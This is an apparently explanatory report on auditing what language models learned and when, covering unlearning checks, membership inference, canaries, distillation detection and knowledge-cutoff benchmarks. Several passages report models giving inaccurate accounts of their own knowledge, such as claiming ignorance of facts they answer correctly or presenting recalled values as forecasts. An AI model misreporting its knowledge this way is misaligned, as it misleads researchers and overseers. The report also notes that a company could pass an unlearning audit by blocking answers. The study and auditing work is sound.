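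Exact unlearning requires more than a list of the remaining documents, because their order, the random settings and the hardware also affect the weights. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes software that repeats the original training plan but replaces each deleted document with a dummy that has no effect on the weights. Without the dummies, later documents would move up to fill the gaps, and the changed batches would produce a different model.

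Even a perfect repeat of training without the listed text only ends the model's exposure to that text. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the sentences supporting certain facts and retrained their models, which still answered correctly on more than half of those facts. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) points out that unlearning methods start from a defined set of text to forget and don't establish what the model has memorised.

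The simplest check on approximate unlearning is to ask the model questions about the removed text. A wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is gone, because the model may still recall it when asked in a different format. Elhelo and colleagues disabled small sets of components that a model needed to recall a given fact in a given format. In one group of tests, accuracy fell by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered at once, but by 12 to 30 per cent when it could reason first.

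Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked inside the models as well. They trained classifiers on the internal activity of the original and unlearned models to identify which texts belonged to the set for removal. They then estimated how much of this information the two models shared, on a scale where a perfect yes-or-no distinction is worth at most 1 bit. These are some of their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

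| Method | Similarity of outputs to a model trained without the text (1 is best) | Information remaining, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the text badly | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| SimNPO, which trains the model to disfavour the original answers | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| RMU, which alters the model's internal activity on the text | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Retraining without the text | 1.00 | 0.002 |

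SimNPO and RMU look almost equal when judged by their outputs, but SimNPO left an estimated nearly two times as much information inside the model. The estimate is a lower bound, so a high figure is good evidence that removal was incomplete, but a low figure doesn't prove that it was complete. It also measures whether the model distinguishes the removed texts from others, not whether a user could obtain the facts in them. Still, models with higher figures were more vulnerable to known methods of recovering removed knowledge.

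A company may also have to give the person who asked for deletion some evidence that it happened. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a measure that the company computes from both models:

G = average over the answer's tokens of (log-probability in the original model − log-probability in the unlearned model)

If G is much higher for the deleted text than for the text the company kept, unlearning specifically changed how the model treats the deleted text. Eight of the eleven methods passed this test in the main comparison. None of those eight also achieved all three other goals: making the model forget the text, preserving its other abilities, and not revealing to outsiders that something had been removed.

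Tiwary and colleagues' remedy shows a weakness in such evidence. They first train the unlearned model to increase G directly where it is too low. The system then drafts answers with the original model and rejects any draft with a high G. This improved the scores, but the system still uses the original weights, which may retain some of the deleted text. A company could therefore report a successful audit even if it had only blocked certain answers.

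A date for when a model "stopped knowing" a fact needs the same precision as a date for when it learned it. The company can give the date it replaced the old release and the date from which the new one failed a stated set of tests for the fact. Neither is the date the information disappeared from the weights, and approximate unlearning methods may never fully remove it.

### What a developer would have to keep

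| Record | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|
| Order of the training data, including batches and random settings | When the model processed a document |
| Dated checkpoints | Between which dates it began or ceased to answer a question |
| Every released version and its dates of use | What the model in use on a given day could answer |
| A log of updates, with the data and weight changes for each | Which update added or displaced a fact |
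| A log of deletions, with the text removed, the method and the tests | What the developer removed, from which release, and how well |

The update log is necessary even if the developer keeps a hash of the released model. Many developers distribute models in a compressed form that rounds each weight to one of 16 values. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to store new facts in adjustments too small to change the rounded values. In tests on published models, the adjusted models recalled 83 to 99 per cent of a collection of new facts. The adjustments are in a separate file and the original file does not change, so an auditor who checked only the original file's hash would conclude that nothing had changed.

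Storing 105 checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight would take about 6.7 terabytes, and repeating the training exactly would require further data. Keeping checkpoints can also conflict with deletion requests. The audits by Goel and colleagues and by Tiwary and colleagues both need the original model, so a company that destroys it to honour a request can no longer use either audit to check the result.

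The bank could keep all these records for its own fine-tuning, but it would depend on the supplier for records of the model it bought. If the regulator had only that model's weights, it could test what the model can answer but couldn't look up when the model processed a document.

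## Statistical tests of whether a text was used in training

Without the supplier's training records, the regulator could still measure how well the supplier's model predicts the text of the false filing. Training on a text makes a model better at predicting it, so an unusually good prediction suggests that the text was in the training data. Tests of this kind are called membership inference tests. The main difficulty is deciding how good a prediction must be to count as unusual.

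### From a score to an accusation

A membership test gives each text a score. The simplest score is the model's average loss on the text, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Some texts are easy for any model to predict, so the auditor also scores a comparison group of similar texts that the developer did not use. The auditor sets a threshold and flags every text whose loss falls below it. If 5 of 100 comparison texts fall below the threshold, the test has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags.

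Even a modest false positive rate can make most accusations wrong. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 company filings, of which the developer used 100. A test with a true positive rate of 50 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent flags 50 of the filings that the developer used and 495 of the 9,900 that it did not. Of these 545 accusations, 91 per cent are wrong. If the developer had used 5,000 of the filings, the same test would flag 2,500 correctly and 250 wrongly, and 91 per cent of the accusations would be right. In general,

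share of accusations that are right = t × u / (t × u + f × (1 − u))

where *t* is the true positive rate, *f* is the false positive rate and *u* is the share of the tested texts that the developer used. An outside auditor rarely knows *u*.

### Why an outsider cannot measure the false positive rate

The auditor in this example knew the test's error rates. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an outsider cannot establish a test's false positive rate for a large commercial model. Here, that rate is the probability that the test would flag the false filing if the developer had collected it but removed it before training. To measure it, the auditor would have to train many models on the rest of the data and count how often the test flagged the filing. An outsider does not know the rest of the data or the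 training method, and could not afford the computing.

Researchers usually compare against other texts in place of these missing models. They often choose text published after the model's cutoff, which the developer cannot have used. But later filings name different firms and refer to later events, so the model may predict older filings better even if it was never trained on them.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, measured how test results change when training texts and the texts they are compared with differ in quality, date and vocabulary. They used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and rated each test by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen training text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen other text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When they stopped matching the two groups on these traits, AUCs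 changed by up to 0.42. On a collection of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised one test's AUC by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31, so an auditor could not simply correct for it.

Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the mismatch, but this works only for texts from those few weeks. Even the texts from before the cutoff may be missing from the training data, because the developer may have last copied their source long before then.

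Another proposed test compares how well a model predicts a published text with how well it predicts drafts that the author never released. Zhang and colleagues challenge this with an imaginary case in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained without the books would still predict "Harry Potter" better than "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles repeat the name. Likewise, a model might predict the false filing well because its training data included a credit report that quoted it.

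An accused developer could use these weaknesses in its defence. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests which rarely flagged unused images across a whole dataset often flagged those that closely resembled a training image, with a false positive rate up to several thousand times higher. In court, the developer could show that the auditor's test also flags look-alikes made after training. Rezaei and Liu describe a similar problem in firearm matching, where the measured false positive rate rose from 0.02 to 1.5 per cent when a study no longer guaranteed that the right gun was among the candidates. They conclude that membership tests can guide an investigation but should not be the only evidence for an accusation.

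Zhang and colleagues' argument does not apply when the auditor can repeat the training. The bank could fine-tune its base model many times without the false filing and count how often the test still flagged the filing.

### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

Zhang and colleagues accept planted canaries, watermarked data and extraction of the text itself as sound evidence. A canary is a meaningless string that a publisher hides in a text before releasing it. Suppose the companies register draws one string at random from a list of 1,000 and hides it in the code of a web page. Later, an auditor measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them. If the developer did not use the page, the register's choice had no effect on the model, so the chosen string is equally likely to be at any position in the ranking. The probability that it is among the *k* best-predicted of *N* strings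 is therefore at most

k / N

With *k* at 10 and *N* at 1,000, the false positive rate is at most 1 per cent. The auditor does not need to train any models, because this rate follows from the register's random draw. The canary string must carry no useful information, so nobody has a reason to repeat it elsewhere. If another site copies the whole page, including the canary, the auditor cannot tell from a positive result which copy the developer used.

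In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) made canaries from invisible characters. They split each mark into a cue and a reply, hid both in a set of documents and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on them. The auditor gives the model the cue and checks whether it produces the reply, which requires only ordinary text access. With 40 to 60 marked documents among 1,000, the method detected 96.7 per cent of the marks, and the models never produced the reply for any of 99 unused marks. The guaranteed upper limit on the false positive rate is still 1 per cent, because they compared each mark with only 99 others. Li and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and a developer who knows about the marks can delete the invisible characters.

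To watermark text, a publisher randomly divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then has a program write the text with a slight preference for green words. A model trained on enough of this text also comes to favour green words. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage expected to contain about 9 green tokens by chance contains 28, which has a probability of about 7 in 100 trillion. They report that training on watermarked text can be detected when as little as 5 per cent of the training text is watermarked. This method would be hard for a register to use, because it cannot reword legal filings and supplies only a tiny part of most models' training text.

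In extraction, the auditor prompts the model to reproduce the text. If the auditor tries *P* prompts and there are *U* plausible continuations, all about equally likely, the false positive rate is at most roughly *P*/*U*. With 100 prompts and 10 million plausible continuations, the bound is about 1 in 100,000. The passage should be at least 50 tokens or so and unpredictable, and the prompt must not reveal it, because a model can continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" without having memorised anything. Plaintiffs in copyright cases against AI developers have relied on extracted passages.

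Canaries and watermarks have to be in the text before the developer copies it. The register published the false filing without either, so extraction is the only test left. A one-line statement that a firm is insolvent is too short and predictable for extraction to work.

### One document or a whole collection

When training data is public, researchers can use it to check whether membership tests give the right answer. Shi and colleagues compared 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They matched the training texts and comparison texts so closely that a program given only the words could not tell them apart. The best AUC, averaged over model sizes and training stages, was only 0.68. Two tests reached it, including one of the oldest and simplest, which adjusts the loss for how much a standard program can compress the text. Purpose-built maths problems were much easier to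 detect than other texts. The more effective tests averaged an AUC of 0.86 on these problems and 0.59 on everything else.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, researchers repeated a late stage of training, covering 50 billion tokens, for the Allen Institute's 1-billion-parameter model. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. They then compared their model with the Allen Institute's original, which had processed the same data in the same order without the additions. An outside auditor would not have such a closely matched model for comparison.

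The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair added to the training data once. Training clearly had an effect, since the model's predictions improved more for the added document than for its partner in 85.4 per cent of pairs. But when the test was applied to single documents, its AUC was 0.767, and at a false positive rate of 1 per cent it identified only 3.8 per cent of the added documents. At that rate, if a developer had used 200 of 100,000 documents, the test would flag about 8 of those 200 and 998 of the others. Without a second model for comparison, the best test had an AUC of 0.566.

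A collection is much easier to detect than a single document, because the large differences between documents average out. With 13 matched pairs, the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the developer had used the collection, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if it had not. An auditor who had only the checkpoint from before this stage of training would need 87 pairs.

These figures depend on a fair comparison group. The added documents also improved the model's predictions of similar documents it had never processed. For scientific papers, this indirect gain was almost twice the extra gain from adding the paper itself. When the researchers compared 13 unused papers with posts from question-and-answer sites, the test wrongly flagged the papers in more than 99.9 per cent of trials. An auditor testing for the use of March's filings would need similar filings that the developer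 could not have used, but a register that publishes every filing has none from that month.

Some single documents are easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each type of text, the test caught 52 per cent of the short question-and-answer posts but only 5.5 per cent of full scientific papers. In a smaller experiment, the detection rate for papers rose from 6 per cent with one copy in the training data to 41 per cent with four copies and 79 per cent with eight. A short filing that many sites had copied word for word might therefore be detectable, if the auditor had a closely matched model and suitable comparison filings.

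### Testing whether one model descends from another

A supplier may have built its model from another company's, either by fine-tuning that model's weights or by distilling from its outputs. If the regulator could establish this, it would know who else might hold relevant training records.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a model was built from another model's weights. The test works because later training weakens the effect of earlier text without removing it, so a model tends to predict recently processed text slightly better. The title compares this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible under newer writing. The original developer takes a sample of its training texts and measures whether the suspect model's predictions improve with a text's position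 in the training order. If the suspect model descends from the original, it tends to predict the later texts better. If it is independent, any such correlation is due to chance, because the developer shuffled the texts at random. As with a canary, this random choice lets the auditor calculate the false positive rate exactly.

The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but become clear over enough texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from the public Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. They also found strong evidence that a widely used Pythia model, documented as trained on data without duplicates, was trained on the version with duplicates. When the developer has only text generated by the suspect model, one version of the test needs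 several hundred thousand tokens. Another can work with a few hundred but requires repeating the last part of training several times.

For distillation, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, test whether a model has become better at predicting the answers of a particular "teacher" model. For each answer from a candidate teacher they compute

score = log-probability in the suspect model − log-probability in an earlier version of it

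averaged over the answer's tokens. The candidate with the highest scores is the likely teacher. In controlled tests with four candidates, the method identified the right teacher for all 19 distilled models. Without the earlier version, the same measure was right in 29 per cent of cases for one teacher and never for the other two.

Rawat and colleagues' method needs an earlier version of the model from before the distillation. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, tested the method on 12 public models descended from two that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model. On maths prompts, it identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 when it used versions from before distillation, but of only 3 when it used versions from after. On conversational prompts, it identified R1 for at most 4, even with versions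 from before distillation.

Jang and colleagues' own method needs only text. It compares how often models use short sequences of grammatical categories, such as an article followed by an adjective and a noun. It identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 models on all four sets of prompts, but the models share one teacher and two parents, so they are weaker evidence than 12 unrelated cases. Even when the method does not identify a teacher, distillation may have happened at an earlier stage.

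Fine-tuning often takes little enough compute that an auditor can measure the false positive rate directly. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) describes training models in pairs that differ only in whether they learn from the teacher's answers or from independent ones. The scores of the two groups did not overlap.

If the lineage is already known, an investigator can examine single sentences. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) take an answer from a distilled model and score each sentence by the geometric mean of its token probabilities in the teacher, the student before distillation and the distilled model. A sentence of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, scores 0.6. If a sentence scores much higher in the teacher than in the original student, they attribute it to the teacher, and if it scores much lower,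 to the student. If the two scores are close, they check whether distillation made the sentence more likely.

On maths and science questions, over 70 per cent of the output on average consisted of sentences that came from the teacher or that distillation had made more likely. If the method attributed "the firm is insolvent" to the teacher, the regulator would have reason to ask for the teacher's training records. This would not prove that the teacher was trained on the filing, because the method compares only probabilities.

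### What the tests can show about dates

A membership score cannot show when during training a model processed a document. In the controlled OLMo 2 study, documents added early and late had almost the same effect on the finished model. Early documents had a larger effect at first, because training steps changed the weights more early on, but the model kept at most 21 per cent of that effect, compared with up to 82 per cent for the latest documents.

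| Test | What the auditor needs | What a positive result shows about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Membership score | Token probabilities, comparison texts and ideally a closely matched model | The model processed the text before its release |
| Canary or watermark | The publisher's record of the mark, and the model's text or probabilities | The model processed the marked text after the publisher released it |
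| Extraction | The model's text | The model processed the passage after someone wrote it |
| Training-order test | The original model's training order, and the suspect model's text or probabilities | The suspect model was built from a training run that its developer may be able to date |
| Distillation test | Answers from candidate teachers; for some methods, token probabilities and an earlier version | The distillation took place after the teacher existed |
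| Sentence tracing | Token probabilities from all three models | Nothing about dates |

A register could get more precise dates from canaries by using a new mark each month. Li and colleagues could still detect marks when a fine-tuning dataset contained 50 different ones. Their procedure also records a cryptographic commitment to each mark when the publisher chooses it, so nobody can pick a convenient mark afterwards. If the bank's model reproduced a mark that the register first used on 1 March 2026, the regulator could conclude that the bank had trained it on March filings between 1 March and its release on 9 March. The test would probably work only if the bank had used a few dozen marked filings, and it would not show whether the false one was among them.

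## Dating a model's knowledge by questioning it

A membership test starts from one particular text, but an investigator can also ask a model about hundreds of events whose dates are known and look for the month in which its answers stop being right. This needs only ordinary access to the model. Suppose the bank bought its model in March 2026 and the regulator questions the supplier's original version. If that version correctly answers questions about early March, its training data may have included the false filing. If its answers stop being right in autumn 2025, the assistant probably got the claim from the bank's fine-tuning or document store.

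### Why one model has several cutoffs

A stated cutoff is the date a developer gives for the end of a model's knowledge or training data. An effective cutoff is the date after which the model's measured knowledge of dated facts declines. The two can differ even when the stated cutoff is correct.

Developers train models in stages, and the data for each stage may end at a different date. After pretraining, developers use example conversations, human ratings and similar material to turn the model into a usable assistant. This post-training material can mention events from after the pretraining data ends, but it covers far fewer events than the pretraining data does. Coverage also varies by subject. Thousands of articles report a central bank's interest-rate decision within a day, while a small firm's accounts may appear only on a register that the developer last copied a year earlier.

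Old copies of documents are another cause. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff". A model has a separate effective cutoff for each source, such as Wikipedia, which is the date of the version of that source the model matches most closely. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity, a form of prediction error, on the opening of every version. After discarding the most extreme values, they averaged the rest for each month and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

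The method worked as expected on models trained on the Pile, a public text collection that gives extra weight to a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia. Those models predicted the March 2020 versions best. RedPajama's training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but surprisingly, the model best matched the Wikipedia of 2019.

The training data was public, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia articles in it were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. A crawl made in 2023 also picks up sites that copied an article years earlier and never updated it. Software for removing duplicates missed many of these copies, some of which differed only in details such as citation numbers. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded every page on Wikipedia's own site from the training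 data, but the model still matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020.

A model with a recent stated cutoff may therefore still have outdated information about a firm. If ten websites had copied the false insolvency filing and only one had published the correction, a model trained on all of them might still give the older claim.

### Questions about the news

Measuring perplexity requires the probabilities a model gives to each word, which developers of commercial models often withhold. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, used only the models' written answers. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, and the researchers checked all of them by hand and kept 1,713. They rejected questions that someone could have answered before the event, such as one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

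Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. The researchers ordered the grades by event date and used a standard algorithm to find where the average dropped. The algorithm can detect more than one drop, so it can find several cutoffs in one model. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 is close to the second drop but does not reflect the first.

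Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier drop may mark the end of a first round of pretraining, followed by a thinner update. Their results give some reason to doubt this. At least 13 of the 35 models they tested, from nine companies, show a drop in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that so many companies ended a round of training in the same month. The questions may instead become harder at that point, or the web text that all these companies use may have changed.

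Refusals also complicate the measurement. The researchers told the models to write "I don't know" if they did not know an answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29 per cent of questions in the first period, 47 per cent in the second and 95 per cent in the third. A developer can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even if its training data runs later, and the measured cutoff would then reflect that refusal training.

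The newer GPT-6 Astra shows how large this effect can be. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, gave it 1,800 four-option questions about financial facts that became public between January and September 2026. When it was free to answer "IDK", it did so 96.4 per cent of the time. When it had to choose an option, it was right 53.8 per cent of the time. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, it must have known a share *k* of the answers such that

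k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.538

which gives a *k* of about 38 per cent. The true share could be lower, because a model can sometimes rule out an option without knowing the answer. Even so, an investigator who counted refusals as ignorance would have missed most of what the model could answer.

### Fitting a boundary to monthly scores

Li and colleagues built FinCutBench for backtests, in which researchers run a forecasting method on past data and compare its forecasts with what happened. A language model's training data may include the outcome, in which case the model may be recalling it rather than forecasting it. Researchers call this error look-ahead bias. To avoid it, they need to know which period the model's knowledge covers.

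The benchmark has 9,000 four-option questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in English about US markets and half in Chinese about Chinese markets. Each question belongs to the month in which its answer became public, so a question about US inflation in July belongs to August. In the main test the model must choose an option, and it answers every question three times.

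A statistical test first checks that accuracy in the earlier months was above both the 25 per cent expected from guessing and the accuracy in later months. If it was, the software fits a line with three parts: a high level, a straight decline and a low level. *S* is the last month at the high level, and *B*, the boundary, is the first month at the low level. For a month *t* between them,

fitted accuracy = low + (high − low) × (B − t) / (B − S)

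The software tries every allowed pair of *S* and *B* and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Here is a short invented series, in per cent:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 80 | 80 | 80 | 62 | 45 | 27 | 27 |
| Fitted, with S = 3 and B = 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 62.3 | 44.7 | 27 | 27 |

The decline starts after month 3, and the boundary is month 6. The squared errors add up to about 0.2. With the boundary at month 5, they would add up to about 242 even with the best choice of high and low levels.

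The software then repeats the fit, requiring the low level to last at least three months instead of two, and accepts the result only if neither date moves by more than one month. In the example, the boundary moves to month 5, which is just within the limit. Real series cover at least 13 months. Li and colleagues also recalculated each boundary on 1,000 random resamples of the questions to see how much it depended on the choice of questions.

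They compared the results with the developers' stated knowledge cutoffs:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary | Difference | Middle 90% of resampled boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | +2 months | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | +4 months | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | 0 | March to June 2026 |
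| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 0 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | 0 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

Both OpenAI models could answer questions about events after their stated cutoffs. The result for Astra is precise, but the gap for Sol could be as small as one month. A researcher who trusted Sol's stated cutoff and started a backtest in March 2026 would have included months whose outcomes the model could already answer some questions about.

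The later questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four older Qwen2.5 models, released before any of the events. From the first four months of the period used for Astra to the last four, the older models' accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points and Astra's by 50.2. Harder questions can therefore explain only a small part of Astra's decline.

The boundary also depends on the subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it was March 2026 for market movements, June for industries and August for economic data and policy. August is the latest date the method could return, however. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the boundary was March for US questions and June for Chinese ones, even though it answered more of the US questions correctly.

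Li and colleagues then tested whether these dates matter in practice. They asked Sol for the earnings per share of 50 large US companies and accepted answers within 5 cents or 10 per cent, whichever was larger. Sol was right 87 per cent of the time for results published before its decline began and 31 per cent for those published after its boundary. For an older model, the figures were 13 and 4 per cent. But when they gave Sol the documents available before each quarter and asked for a forecast, they could not detect its errors growing any faster than the older model's. Look-ahead bias may therefore be severe in one task and too small to detect in another, even with the same model and companies.

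### Changing the date on the same data

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, looked for look-ahead bias in the forecasting task itself. The test uses 258 monthly summaries of US economic data from January 2005 to June 2026, each containing only the figures published by that month. The model reads a summary and writes eight short hypotheses, each predicting a direction. Jia prepared four versions of the task:

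| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Revealed | The data, the date and other details that help to identify the period |
| Date only | The data and the date, without the other details |
| Masked | The data alone |
| Wrong date | The data with a date 66 months away from the true one |

For each version, Jia calculated how much more often the model made pessimistic predictions for 11 crisis months, such as October 2008, than for 36 calm months. The date-only and masked versions contain the same data, so any difference between them comes from the date. For Claude Haiku 4.5, adding the date widened the gap between crisis and calm months by 38 percentage points. With wrong dates, the gap was 50 points wider when Jia sorted the answers by the false dates than by the true ones. The model was using what it had learned about the stated period, even when the data came from another one.

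Adding the date clearly changed the predictions of all six models from 2026, four of the five from 2025, and none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure the effect. One of those three, Llama 3.1 70B, could recall outcomes up to December 2023, but adding the date did not detectably change its predictions. A model that can recall past outcomes therefore does not necessarily use them in its forecasts.

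Jia also tested each of 15 models by giving it only a date and asking 20 times for the outcome that followed. Jia defined a model's cutoff as the last month in which its recall rate was above 0.1. Three small models were right no more often than chance, so Jia gave no cutoff for them. The other 12 had cutoffs between December 2023 and October 2025. Seven of those also had an officially stated cutoff. The measured cutoff was earlier than the stated one for five models, the same for one and a month later for another. The largest gap was eight months, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a stated cutoff of January 2025 and a measured cutoff of May 2024.

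Some of these results depend on how the model is run. Jia tested the same weights of Qwen3.6-27B at three levels of numerical precision. Adding the date widened the gap by 19 points at 8 bits per weight, 17 points at 4 bits and 6 points at 16 bits, the last of which was too small to distinguish from zero. The measured cutoff hardly changed with precision, but temperature and the recall threshold had larger effects on some cutoffs. When Jia repeated the recall test on three models at lower temperatures, one model's cutoff moved by four months. Varying the recall threshold between 0.05 and 0.2 moved most cutoffs by no more than a month, but moved Kimi-K2.6's by up to nine months.

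Reasoning settings can make a test impossible. Kimi-K2.6's provider does not let users turn off its reasoning, and when Jia asked the model to work out the date of unlabelled data, it reached its output limit before answering for 256 of the 258 months. Several recent services also turn on web search by default, and a model with search can answer questions about events that happened long after its training ended. A regulator who questions the bank's model in June should therefore turn search off and record the model version, precision, temperature and reasoning settings.

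### What a model claims to know

Asking a model for its cutoff is easier than measuring it, but the answers are often wrong. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, while its measured cutoff was September 2023 and OpenAI's stated cutoff was July 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, nine months before the cutoff Anthropic stated.

A model might still be able to tell whether it knows a particular fact. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* using FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026. It contains 1,353 monthly economic figures (such as inflation and exchange rates), 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The correct answer is the value published at the time, not a later revision.

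The model receives four separate prompts about each fact. In the first, it chooses the correct value from four options, or from three for interest-rate decisions. In the second, it has to recall the value, and each option appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing. In the third, it has to predict the value, and the options come in similar pairs. The fourth is the same as the third, except that the model is told to assume that today is the last day of the month before the one in question.

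A model can get many such questions right without knowing the answer. Choosing the option closest to the previous month's value would give the right answer for 47 per cent of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues left these out when they measured knowledge. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78 per cent of the months, so the researchers calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and no change, and averaged the three. After these controls, 1,340 facts remained, and guessing would score about 27 per cent on them.

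| Model | Correct on controlled facts | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

GPT-5 answered 76 per cent of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38 per cent of all 2,226 facts. The two figures are not exactly comparable because the full set includes easier facts, but the gap also appears within the controlled facts. GPT-5 said it did not know 46 per cent of the controlled facts from before its measured cutoff, yet it answered 75 per cent of these supposedly unknown facts correctly. It said it knew none of the facts from after the cutoff but answered 33 per cent of them correctly.

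Removing every fact the model claims to know from a backtest would leave most of the look-ahead bias in place with GPT-5. The filter would work better with Llama, whose accuracy on the facts it claimed not to know was close to chance, but it would remove 78 per cent of the controlled facts from before the model's cutoff. Two small Qwen models claimed knowledge of about 70 per cent of the facts but got only 36 to 37 per cent of the controlled ones right, so their claims were of little use.

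The gap was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 chose the right price 59 per cent of the time but answered that it knew the price 5 per cent of the time. Some of this gap may arise because recognising a value is easier than recalling it. "I do not know this value" could then fairly describe what the model can recall, but it would still be a poor guide to whether the model can use the outcome in a backtest.

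Models can also claim knowledge they do not have. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts dated after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know facts from as late as the first quarter of 2023. Its stated cutoff is December 2023, ten quarters after its measured knowledge of these facts ended. GPT-5's knowledge and claims both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff of September 2024.

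### Telling a model to answer as of a past date

Researchers who run backtests often tell the model to ignore everything after the forecast date. FinDendro's third and fourth prompts differ only in this instruction, so comparing their results shows its effect.

| Model | Claims to know, without and with a past date | Correct, without and with a past date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
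| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |

The instruction almost eliminated GPT-5's claims to know the outcome, but its accuracy stayed the same. For instance, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021 but correctly chose 55.51 dollars as its best guess. When told the date was 31 December 2020, it "predicted" the same price. On facts from before its cutoff, 82 per cent of the answers it labelled as predictions were right. Its accuracy was 39 per cent on later facts, which it really had to predict, and a backtest would have counted the difference as forecasting skill.

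Better instructions can help models keep to a date limit. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions about events, changes in the meanings of words, and the indirect consequences of events. When simply told to ignore everything after a given date, the models gave a suitable answer 39 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. The lowest score was Llama-3.3-70B's on indirect consequences. It rose to 59 per cent when the model first had to restate the date limit and then list relevant facts with their years.

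Asking a model to reason step by step often worsened its results. GPT-4o's score on indirect consequences fell from 51 to 25 per cent. Asai and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning brings up later facts that the model then uses.

In another test, they asked Llama whether 900 historical events had ever happened, while telling it that its knowledge ended in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. The right answer was always no. Llama gave that answer 72 per cent of the time on average with the plain instruction, and 90 per cent with the best prompt. A model could score 100 per cent by always answering no, so a high score shows only that it is following the instruction. The knowledge is still in its weights, and FinDendro's results show that this knowledge can affect a choice between numbers. To rule out look-ahead bias, a researcher needs outcomes from after the model's training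 or a model trained only on text from before the outcomes. Qian and colleagues tested small models trained only on earlier text, and these were close to chance even on facts from before their cutoffs.

### Why the measured dates disagree

FinCutBench found cutoffs at or after the stated dates, while HindsightBench mostly found earlier ones. Some models appear in more than one study:

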